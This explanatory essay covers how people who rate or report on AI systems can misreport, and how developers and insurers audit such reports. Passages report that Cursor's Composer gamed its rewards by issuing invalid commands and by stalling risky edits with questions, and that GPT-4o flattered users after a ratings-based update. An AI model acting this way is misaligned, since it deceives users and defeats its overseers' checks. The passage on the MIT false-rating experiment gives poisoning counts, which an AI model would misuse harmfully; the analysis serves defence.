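# Overseeing AI systems when the people who report on them may misreport

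## Who reports on an AI system and what a false report can gain

Developers learn how their artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave partly from what people tell them. Users rate answers, business customers state whether a task got done, cardholders dispute charges, and paid annotators compare outputs. Developers use these statements to train, bill for and judge the systems, and some of the people who make them would gain from making false ones. Insurers and card networks have dealt with the same problem for decades. A *reporter* is anyone whose statement about an AI system's output or result is used to train, bill for or judge the system. An *auditor* is the party that receives the reports and decides which to check, such as an insurer, a bank or an AI developer. A *misreport* is a report that the reporter knows is false or exaggerated and makes to gain some advantage.

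*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, specifies how a client can hire an AI agent through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds and releases money by fixed rules. The client describes a job, names an "evaluator" and locks the fee in the contract. The agent does the work and submits a reference to it. If the evaluator marks the job as completed, the contract pays the agent. If the evaluator marks it as rejected, the contract returns the fee to the client. The evaluator can be an outside party, a program that runs checks, or the client, who would get the fee back by rejecting the work.

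Suppose a client locks $200 for a market survey, acts as its own evaluator, and receives a good survey. The client loses the $200 if it marks the job completed but gets it back if it rejects the job, and the standard makes giving a reason for rejection optional. The client can also get the money back without lying, because anyone can trigger the refund once the deadline passes without a verdict. Crapis and colleagues point out that a client cannot unilaterally take the money back after the agent has submitted work, but this does not protect the agent when the client is also the evaluator. A false rejection may also hurt the agent's later business, since Crapis and colleagues recommend that reputation systems treat a rejection as a negative or neutral signal, depending on the reason and on who rejected the job. The agent could withhold the file until it is paid, because the contract stores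 only a reference, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. That does not help with many services, such as answering an angry customer or moving a database, because the client has the benefit once the work is done.

Having people report on an AI system reverses the usual roles. Economists describe delegation with a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it and knows more about how it went. In most writing on AI, the user is the principal and the AI system is the agent that may hide what it knows. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that knows whether its task is easy or hard and sends the user a high or low report. Honest agents report every easy task high, and a strategic agent may report a hard one high as well. Reporting an easy task low benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good evidence of an easy task as a high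 one. In this model the user is suspicious of the AI system, and when the user later announces that the job failed, people ordinarily take that as evidence about the agent.

The Ethereum client, by contrast, has $200 at stake in its verdict on the survey. The client knows whether the survey was useful, and the agent's owner does not. Economists call knowledge *private information* when one party has it and the other can get it only by spending time or money, or cannot get it at all. Both problems can occur in the same transaction, with an agent that overstates its work and a client that denies having received any.

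### Four kinds of report

The client's verdict is an outcome report, a statement of whether the AI system did what the customer asked, and the gain from falsifying it is a lower bill. Large vendors have begun to sell on similar terms. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* describes a customer-service agent for which the software company Salesforce charges $2 per resolved inquiry, and nothing if the user's final feedback is explicitly negative. OpenAI has also offered some major customers payment by result, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. In the Salesforce case, a member of the public gives the feedback, but the business that deployed the agent pays, so a false complaint saves $2 for the business and not for the person who complains. Any temptation therefore lies with the business, which would have to influence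 what its customers click.

Customers can file false disputes or refund claims after they pay. For example, a subscriber might use an AI service for a month, then tell the bank that the charge was unauthorized or that the service never worked. If the claim succeeds, the subscriber gets the money back, usually after benefiting from the service. Card networks use the term "first-party misuse" for cases where a cardholder disputes a legitimate purchase.

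Companies pay people to compare or grade model outputs. An annotator who is paid a fixed sum per label earns the same whatever the label says, and can earn it faster by not reading the outputs.

Ordinary users and volunteers also report on AI systems, through ratings that developers feed into training. Even if nobody pays them, they can gain from a false rating, because it can make the model behave a little more as they would like for everybody who uses it. A firm might want its products recommended, or a campaigner might want a subject handled in a certain way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models this mathematically (a rule is *strategyproof* if no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report). In one of its examples, a labeler who disagrees strongly with all the others claims to care a great deal about a feature of the outputs that nobody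 actually cares about, and so gains significant influence over the model's resulting behavior. The paper also proves that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, degrade the outcome without limit. This theorem concerns a constructed case and does not measure how exposed any deployed system is, but it does show that a labeler can do harm even when outnumbered.

### How a rating reaches the model

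The training method that uses these ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model writes two replies to a prompt, such as a request to explain a phone contract. A person reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is a *preference label*. The developer uses many of these labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how highly people would rate a reply. The developer then adjusts the original model by trial and error so that it produces replies that the reward model scores highly.

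Between the labels and the scores stands a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe as a prevalent choice for reward models. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two replies, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a reply. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

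If the replies score 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. The developer has the labels but not the scores, so the training procedure adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. If 73 people in 100 pick the first reply, the fitted gap is about 1. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same labeled pairs to adjust the language model directly, without a reward model.

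### Error, low effort, self-interest and sabotage

A wrong label is not always a misreport. A rater who prefers a reply because its invented citation is convincing has made an honest error. A rater who clicks without reading to save effort is harder to classify, because they have no wish to change the model in any direction but still pass off a guess as a judgment. A self-interested misreporter knows which reply is better and picks the other to gain money or influence. A saboteur wants to make the system worse and gains nothing else from the false report. Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their own annotators, who mislabel at random to save effort, and those in a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, who misstate their preferences to sway the aggregate.

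The Bradley-Terry formula shows roughly how much the difference between careless and deliberate mislabeling matters. Liu and colleagues treat a careless label as a coin flip. Careful raters split 73 to 27 on the pair of replies above. If coin flips replace a fifth of the labels, the share for the reply the majority prefers falls to 68%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. If the same fifth instead comes from misreporters who always pick the worse reply, the share falls to 58% and the gap to about 0.34. Coin flips can shrink the gap towards zero, but in expectation they never reverse it. Coordinated misreports reverse it once they make up about 32% of the labels on that pair, and training then favors the worse reply. A fifth is a plausible share for bad labels in general, since Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, though that noise need not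 be intentional.

Honest mistakes can look like random noise or like a coordinated campaign. If raters err independently of one another, their mistakes are much like random noise. If they share a weakness, such as a liking for confident prose, their mistakes all lean the same way and may look just like a campaign in the data. A lopsided pattern of labels therefore doesn't reveal a motive by itself, and the right remedy depends on the motive. A fine may deter a client who would lie for $200, but it won't help a rater who misread the reply, and a determined saboteur may simply pay it.

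### The claimant's knowledge and the insurer's

Insurance is the best-studied setting in which one party reports a loss and another pays for it. In *Insurance Claims Fraud*, Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner model a policyholder who suffers a loss $\theta$ and files a claim for $\hat{\theta}$. The claim is honest if $\hat{\theta} = \theta$ and fraudulent if $\hat{\theta} > \theta$. The insurer sees only $\hat{\theta}$ unless it pays for an *audit*, which checks whether that one claim is true. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, calls this approach costly state verification and also describes a second approach, costly state falsification, in which the policyholder spends resources to keep an inflated claim from being detected.

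Some insurance claims are invented, such as one for a burglary that never took place. Others inflate a real loss, as when the repair bill for a new dent includes an older scratch. Insurers call this *build-up*. It is more common than invention, and Müller and colleagues note that only a minority of illegitimate claims are said to contain outright fraud. Reports on AI can be false in both ways. The client who rejects a good survey has invented a failure. A client who finds one wrong figure among forty and declares the whole survey worthless has inflated a real fault, which will often be harder to disprove because part of the complaint is true.

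Neither form is rare. British insurers uncovered 139,000 dishonest claims in 2011, worth almost £1 billion, according to trade-association figures that Müller and colleagues cite. In Quebec, an earlier study that Caron and Dionne summarize found fraud in 3 to 6.4% of car insurance claim payments, or 28 to 61 million dollars, in 1994–1995, excluding claims for glass damage only. Caron and Dionne call this a minimum because it counts only observed fraud.

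The parallel holds best for outcome reports and refund claims, where there is usually a fact to find. There may be no such fact behind a preference label, because two careful people can truthfully prefer different replies. In that case, even an auditor with unlimited money would have no loss $\theta$ to measure.

*Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims* (Dionne and Gagné, 2001) tested whether ordinary people adjust their reports to what the reports pay, or whether fraud is the work of a few professionals. It used damage claims that drivers filed with twenty Quebec insurers after accidents in 1992. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. It is there partly to discourage small claims, but it also gives drivers a reason to inflate their claims, especially if they expect no audit. In an invented example, a driver with $900 of damage and a $250 deductible receives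 $650 for an honest claim, and would have to claim $1,150 to recover everything. With a $500 deductible, the same driver would have to claim $1,400.

A higher average claim under a higher deductible would not by itself show dishonesty. A driver with $400 of damage files a claim under a $250 deductible but not under a $500 one, so the average reported loss rises with the deductible even if everyone is honest. Dionne and Gagné therefore jointly estimated one equation for the size of the reported loss, with the deductible among the explanatory factors, and another for the loss above which a given driver files a claim, a threshold the insurer cannot see. After this correction, a higher deductible still went with a higher reported loss, at least in accidents that involved no other vehicle, which are the least likely to have a witness.

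The evidence is statistical, so it can't show that any particular driver misreported. Accidents without a second car also differ from collisions in other ways. Still, the result is hard to explain if drivers reported honestly. A larger deductible gives people more reason to drive carefully, which should if anything reduce their losses, and there is no obvious reason why true repair costs would rise with the deductible only when nobody else was there.

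That study concerns inflated claims. The same two economists looked for invented ones in a 2002 study of car theft, which *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud* (2012) describes. Some Quebec policies carried an endorsement that paid for a brand-new car if the insured one was stolen within about two years of its purchase. The car's market value drops as it ages but the payout does not, so the profit from a staged theft peaks just before the endorsement expires. Drivers who bought the endorsement because they knew they were at high risk would have more thefts throughout its term. Owners who grew careless would have parts and contents stolen more often, as well as whole cars. Staged thefts should appear only as whole-car thefts near the end of the term. The study found that whole-car theft was significantly associated with the endorsement only when the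 endorsement was about to expire.

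## How users' reports change a trained model

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply doesn't change the model immediately. The developer first stores the rating, decides whether to keep it, weighs it against other evidence of what a good reply looks like, trains on the mixture, and tests the new model before releasing it. A false rating does harm only if it gets through all of these steps. Developers have publicly described most of them, but the checks they describe mostly concern privacy, safety and quality, not whether the rater was honest.

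### From the click to the training set

A user who rates a reply usually shares the whole conversation along with the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a similar rule, under which the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also removes the user's history, which could help reveal misreporting. Any search for accounts that always praise the same company would have to happen before the ID is removed.

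Since April 24, 2026, GitHub's policy has allowed it to train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include thumbs ratings and the suggestions that programmers accepted or modified. GitHub excludes data from business customers, and OpenAI does the same by default. The reports that reach training therefore come largely from individuals, many on free accounts, who have less to lose than a company with a contract if the developer catches them misreporting.

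People sometimes read the logged conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Someone who reads a whole conversation could notice that the user had praised a false statement, but no staff could read more than a small part of the conversations.

Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger produce far more conversation than the company can train on, so software does most of the selection. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety problems, then discards prompts that closely resemble others. Finally, it adjusts the mix, for instance so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Discarding similar prompts is meant to keep the data varied, but it would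 probably also remove most copies of a prompt that a campaign repeated thousands of times. The paper's listed constraints do not include a cap on how much one user can contribute.

### How much one reaction weighs

Ratings are rare, and oversampling them makes each one count for more. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant on "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. A plain sample would contain very few hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the reward model's training set of a million examples. Ordinary traffic has 999 replies without a heart for every reply with one, and the training set has nine, so each heart counts about 111 times as much, relative to a reply without one, as it would in a plain sample. Someone who gave hearts to ten replies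 a day would supply as many hearts each day as 10,000 replies of ordinary traffic.

Han and colleagues did little to clean these data. They had noticed that the reward model scored proper refusals low, because users seldom give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so they kept even adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

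Han and colleagues then trained the assistant on a combination of three reward models: one for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, one for safety, with a weight of 0.3, and the one that predicted hearts. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then compared them in a live *A/B test*, giving each version to a random group of real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, against the first version | Helpfulness score, against the first version | Replies containing "bye" |
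|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to close conversations that users had not finished, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Users who left a heart to mean "thanks, that's all" were not lying, but the training procedure treated the heart as a judgment of the reply.

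Ratings can also influence which versions of a model are released. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting model to score ten successive versions of the assistant, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. They propose using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy, to block any version that would do worse. This is sensible as long as the ratings mean what the developer thinks they mean. If they don't, a release test based on ratings will tend to approve versions with the same faults that training on ratings produced.

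### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

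In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the ratings could contribute to sycophancy without dominating training, by taking some influence away from the primary signal and pulling the model slightly towards agreeable replies.

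OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which OpenAI judges partly by thumbs ratings, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

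Neither account mentions dishonest raters, and there is no reason to suspect any. People who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering reply presumably liked it, so an audit of every rating for honesty would have found nothing wrong. The episode still suggests how far casual clicks can move a model, and a dishonest rater would use the same signal. It is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed the handling of memory and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had since "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain the change.

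### Later choices at Meta and Cursor

Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with Meta's characters and explain the cause more specifically. Users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to favor flattery. Users also tend to reward the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, which teaches the model to prefer a long answer to a useful question. Nie and colleagues link the first bias to the ChatGPT episode.

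Meta concluded that predicted thumbs-ups should not be a direct target of reinforcement learning, and uses them only to help rank candidate replies. Existing models write several replies to a prompt, the scoring models pick the best, and the new model learns to imitate it. Under reinforcement learning, a model can drift towards whatever raises its score, including endless goodbyes. Ranking can only choose among replies that some model has already written, so it is less able to amplify a quirk in the ratings, though false ratings could still affect which reply is chosen. The main reward now comes from trained annotators, whose labels Meta can control more closely, but they are also reporters with their own incentives.

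By contrast, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects these responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete feature. In an A/B test, this kind of training raised a measure of whether Composer's code stays in the user's project by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

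Keeping code is a better signal than a heart in one respect, because a programmer who fakes it by leaving bad code in a working project has to live with the bugs. Anyone willing to set up a throwaway project can avoid most of this trouble, so the protection is strongest against false signals from people who use the tool for real work.

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Cursor's model Composer exploited its rewards. Training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and corrected the rewards in both cases.

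Cursor argues that real users make cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do will notice that the code is bad. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and so that users respond sincerely. A user who wants the model to behave badly will reward it for doing so, and this will not look like a fault in the figures. New versions can also come as often as every five hours, which leaves little time to investigate a suspicious pattern before it affects the next version. Cursor runs each version through its own tests first, but these would catch a general decline in quality more easily than a narrow change.

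### What false ratings did in an experiment

Unlike these cases, a study by MIT researchers, revised in 2026, involved deliberate misreports. It measured how false ratings from users with no special access to the system could change small language models. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer in 34% of multiple-choice trials without any false ratings, and in 73% when there were 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. In another test, false ratings raised the rate at which a model accepted claims about an invented animal from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the change.

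Success tracked the number of false ratings more closely than their share of the total. The share matters more when honest raters label the same pair of replies, because their labels count against the false ones. That is the case covered by the Bradley-Terry calculation, in which coordinated misreporters needed about 32% of the labels to reverse a preference. The MIT researchers suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel a consistent set of false ones on a different subject. If nobody else has rated answers about an obscure company, 100 false ratings may be the only evidence about it that the model gets. A large base of honest users then gives less protection than one would expect. It also makes the false ratings harder to find, since an auditor checking at random would need a large sample to be confident of catching even one.

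The results have substantial limits. The researchers' models had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by commercial standards. It is also easier to influence which of two given answers a model chooses than what it writes unprompted. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the fake news, the models mostly gave their original answers, even when 40% of the ratings were false. With 5,000 false ratings in a set of 10,000, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after far fewer false ratings. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

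The effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization, it was about 11% in multiple-choice trials and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to their main method, but the effect there was much larger, at 51% to 65%. They also could not test the filters that commercial developers use, and a step like Meta's removal of near-duplicate prompts might have removed some of the false ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred false ratings can be enough to change a small model without such protections, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude.

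### Why the loss can exceed the gain

An insurer knows in advance the most it can lose to a false claim, even a wholly invented one, because the policy limits the payout, apart from the cost of handling the claim. A driver who inflates a claim gains at most $\hat{\theta} - \theta$, the claimed loss minus the true one, and the insurer loses the same amount plus that handling cost.

A false rating that succeeds changes the answers other people get. If $N$ people receive the altered answer and it costs each of them $h$ on average, the loss is $N \times h$ regardless of what the rater gained, so a prankster could cause as much loss as someone who lied for money. Suppose a broker's false rating leads a chatbot to state, wrongly, that a certain fund is insured against losses, and the broker earns $20,000 in commissions as a result. If a million people ask about the fund and one in a thousand loses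 $1,000 by relying on the answer, the public loses $1 million, or 50 times what the broker made.

Most false ratings will do no harm, because one rating has little effect among so many. Occasionally, though, enough of them point the same way to do a great deal of harm. An insurer can sensibly pay an $80 claim without checking it, since $80 is the most it can lose. A developer doesn't know the most harm a false rating could do, so it has no equally simple way to tell which ratings are safe to accept unchecked. Rules that limit any one reporter's influence on the model could help set such a maximum.

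Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did within days, also limits the damage, but it does not undo the answers already given, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem. Flattery showed up in conversations of every kind, and OpenAI recognized the problem over a weekend. A false statement about one fund, however, would appear only to people who asked about that fund, and most of them would have no reason to doubt it.

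## How often to check: audits, penalties and deterrence

An auditor that can't check every report can still deter lying by checking some of them and penalizing the people it catches. In economists' models of costly verification, the amount of checking needed depends on what a liar stands to gain and lose.

### The basic threshold

Take a customer of an AI service who had no trouble with it and is deciding whether to claim that it failed. If nobody checks the claim, the customer gains a refund of $t$. If the auditor checks it, the customer gets no refund and also loses $B$, which might be a fine or the value of a closed account. A customer who stays honest gains and loses nothing. If the auditor checks each claim with probability $p$, a false claim is worth on average

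$$(1-p)\,t - p\,B$$

Lying does not pay if this is zero or less, which means that

$$p \ge \frac{t}{t+B}$$

With a refund of $100 and a penalty of $100, the auditor has to check at least half of the claims. With a penalty of $400, a fifth is enough. If there is no penalty beyond the lost refund, $B$ is zero and the auditor has to check every claim.

Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, apply much the same set-up to insurance, with $t$ as the payout and $B$ as a fine that goes to the government. They point out that an insurer that checks every claim wastes money, because it could check slightly fewer and still nobody would file a false one. But once audits deter all false claims, they also stop finding any, so each audit looks like a pure expense. The threshold therefore works only if the auditor can commit to keep checking at a loss.

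When a claim exaggerates a real loss, losing the payout for the genuine part can serve as the penalty. In the main numerical example of Müller and colleagues, a policyholder caught inflating a claim receives nothing, even for the real damage. Someone with $800 of damage who claims $1,000 stands to gain $200 and risks losing $800, so the threshold is a fifth. Someone who invents the whole $1,000 has no genuine claim to forfeit, so forfeiture alone leaves $B$ at zero. According to Müller and colleagues, German insurers can also charge the policyholder for the investigation. The policyholder may face court costs too, and often can't get cover from that insurer again.

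### Imperfect audits, conscience and risk

Audits can miss lies. If an audit exposes a lie with probability $d$, and the auditor otherwise pays the refund, the threshold becomes

$$p \ge \frac{t}{d\,(t+B)}$$

With $t$ = $100 and $B$ = $400, the necessary audit rate is 20% if audits expose every lie, 25% if they expose 80% of lies, and 40% if they expose half. If $B$ is only $100, the auditor has to catch half of all lies to deter them, so audits that expose 40% of lies won't be enough even if the auditor checks every claim. Deterrence then requires a better check or a larger penalty.

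An auditor can check less often if customers dislike lying. If a customer would give up $m$ dollars to avoid the discomfort of lying, the threshold under perfect audits falls to $(t-m)/(t+B)$. With $m$ = $30 and the larger penalty, it is 14% instead of 20%, and a customer whose $m$ is above $100 would not lie even if nobody checked. Dionne and colleagues assume that this amount varies among policyholders and that the insurer can't see it. More auditing then reduces fraud gradually, because each increase deters people who mind lying a little less.

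Suppose that 1,000 customers had no trouble but could claim a $100 refund, that $m$ is spread evenly between $0 and $200 among them, and that $B$ is $400. Without audits, half of them lie, which costs the service $50,000. If the service checks 10% of claims, a quarter lie, and if it checks 20%, nobody does, so it checks only honest claims. At $20 a check, this costs $4,000 if there are 1,000 honest claims, far less than the false claims would have cost. If there are 20,000 honest claims, it costs $80,000, and the service would spend less by paying the false claims and checking nothing. Müller and colleagues likewise find that an insurer trying to minimize its costs may not want to eliminate fraud completely.

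Deterring a false report is worth more if the report also alters a model that other people use. The audit rate needed to deter the lie depends on what the liar gains, so it stays the same however much others are harmed. However, an auditor that would sensibly tolerate $50,000 of false refunds might not tolerate the same reports in its training data.

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people are reluctant to lie. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experimental studies in which people could earn more by misreporting something only they knew, such as the roll of a die. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and they remained reluctant when the stakes were 500 times higher. An auditor shouldn't expect the same honesty from its own reporters, because people choose whether to file a complaint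 and one dishonest person can open many accounts.

Dislike of risk also lowers the threshold. Economists represent it with a utility function $u$ that flattens as wealth $W$ grows, so that losing $400 hurts more than four times as much as gaining $100 pleases. Lying then fails to pay when

$$p \ge \frac{u(W+t)-u(W)}{u(W+t)-u(W-B)}$$

If $u$ is the square root function, an audit rate of 14.7% is enough to deter a customer with $500, compared with 20% for someone indifferent to risk. For a customer with $10,000, the rate is 19.8%. Risk aversion therefore helps the auditor mainly when the penalty is large relative to the person's wealth, and helps little against a company that files thousands of claims.

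All these thresholds refer to the audit rate that reporters believe they face. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that extra spending on detection deters nobody until people notice it. If an AI company quietly checks 30% of refund claims but its customers think it checks 5%, the extra checks provide little deterrence.

### Certain checks and random checks

Early models of costly verification did not use random checks. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), two people want to share a risk. One has an income that varies from year to year, and the other can learn its size only through a costly check. They agree in advance how much the first will pay at each level of income and which levels will trigger a check.

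The payment must be the same for every income that goes unchecked. If it were $80 after a middling year and $120 after a good one, the first person would report a middling year in both cases. So any lower payment has to come with a check. Townsend proves, under some assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract of this kind checks every income below a cutoff and none above it. In insurance, this means people bear small losses themselves, as under a deductible, and the insurer verifies every claim for a larger loss.

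The same contract can describe a loan in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender pays to examine the borrower's finances only if the borrower defaults. Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed that, in a model of business lending, this kind of ordinary debt is the best contract that keeps the borrower honest. Lacker explains in *Why Is There Debt?* that the lender can't safely let repayments depend on how well the borrower does, because the borrower can hide resources.

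Checking every report that would lower the payment works even if $B$ is zero, but it is expensive. Townsend found that the parties can often do better by making some checks random. In his example with two possible incomes, someone with the high income loses by claiming the low one if a check is certain. The parties can therefore make the check a little less likely, which saves part of the cost and still keeps the person honest. Townsend called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

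In 1989 Mookherjee and Png showed that random auditing does better than fixed rules, as Dionne and colleagues note. The basic threshold shows why. Whenever a liar has something to lose, the auditor can deter lying without checking every claim. With $t$ = $100 and $B$ = $400, checking a random fifth of claims deters lying as well as checking them all. For 1,000 claims at $20 per check, that cuts the cost from $20,000 to $4,000. Mookherjee and Png's best schemes also reward people whom the auditor checks and finds truthful, so an honest reporter has something to gain from an audit and a liar has more to lose.

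Random checks remain useful when the auditor can make only a fixed number of them. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when only some of them can be checked. The best policy randomly audits certain reports and also adjusts how much people receive. Insurers often seem to follow fixed rules instead, investigating every claim that shows certain warning signs. Dionne and colleagues argue that this still works as random auditing if claimants can't control the signs, because claimants then can't predict whether they will be investigated.

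### Why enormous penalties fail

The threshold seems to let an overseer save money by raising the penalty and auditing less often. With $t$ = $100, a penalty of $9,900 brings the necessary audit rate down to 1%, and one of $99,900 brings it down to 0.1%. Polinsky and Shavell recount that the economist Gary Becker made the general argument in 1968 that as long as a fine is below the maximum, the authorities can raise it, check less often and deter just as well for less money. Polinsky and Shavell also explain why this advice fails.

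Many people can't pay a very large fine. If a customer has $300, a fine can't raise $B$ above $300, so the threshold stays at 25% whatever the contract says. Customers can also hide what they have. An auditor will check too little if it sets its audit rate by the penalty in its terms of service instead of by what it can collect.

Mistaken convictions are a further problem. Suppose audits wrongly find 2% of honest claims false, and that each such finding costs the claimant the refund and the penalty. Out of 10,000 honest claimants, the auditor would punish the following numbers at the threshold rate:

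| Penalty $B$ | Audit rate | Honest people punished | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 100 | $200 | $20,000 |
| $9,900 | 1% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The total stays the same because $p(t+B)$ always equals $t$ at the threshold. A larger penalty concentrates the same loss on fewer innocent people, which is worse for anyone who dislikes risk and much harder to defend to the two people concerned.

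Audit errors also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that if audits wrongly clear a fraction $\varepsilon_A$ of the guilty and wrongly convict a fraction $\varepsilon_C$ of the innocent, the expected fine deters only $1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C$ times as much as it would with perfect audits. With 10% errors of each kind, deterrence falls by a fifth. This holds when honest and dishonest people are equally likely to be checked. If the auditor checks only complaints, a customer with nothing to complain about can avoid the risk of a fine by saying nothing, so wrongful convictions don't weaken the deterrence of false complaints. But they do discourage true complaints, so the developer hears less about real failures.

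A uniform maximum penalty also gives liars no reason to keep their lies small. If a service closes an account for any false claim, a customer who is going to lie anyway might as well ask for a full refund. Polinsky and Shavell add that people see severe punishment for minor acts as unfair. Courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect.

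Government penalties vary widely. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mention in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that a driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. If the toll is $5 and the state charges the full fee, it would have to catch about 5% of evaders to make evasion unprofitable. China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from unlicensed exports. If the whole turnover counts as the gain, China would have to catch between 10% and 20% of offenders to make these exports unprofitable.

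An auditor can also reduce the penalty for people who confess to a lie. Polinsky and Shavell show that this need not weaken deterrence, as long as the reduced penalty stays close to what they would expect to lose by keeping quiet. At the threshold, a customer with a false refund expects to lose $p(t+B)$, which equals $t$. The service can therefore let customers cancel a claim by returning the refund, with no further penalty, and lying still gains them nothing. An AI developer would benefit further if people withdrew false reports before the developer trained on them.

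### Many kinds of report

Customers often choose how much to claim as well as whether to claim, so the auditor needs a separate audit rate for each kind of report. Das and colleagues model a large population in which each person has a true type, such as the severity of a fault, and can report any type. The auditor announces its audit rates in advance. It pays $\text{pay}(k)$ for report $k$, checks that report with probability $p_k$, and takes $\text{pen}(k)$ from anyone whose report turns out to be false. A liar who reports $k$ therefore expects

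$$\text{pay}(k) - p_k\,\text{pen}(k)$$

The penalty $\text{pen}(k)$ includes the return of the payment, so it corresponds to $t+B$ in the basic threshold. To hold the value of lying to some amount $u$, the auditor sets

$$p_k = \frac{\text{pay}(k)-u}{\text{pen}(k)}$$

Suppose an AI company credits customers $20 for a minor fault, $60 for a serious one and $100 for a total failure. Every customer has had at least a minor fault. A customer caught lying loses the credit and another $100, so being caught costs $120, $160 or $200, depending on the claim. To keep the expected payoff from a false claim to at most $50, the company checks 6.25% of the $60 claims, 25% of the $100 claims and none of the $20 claims.

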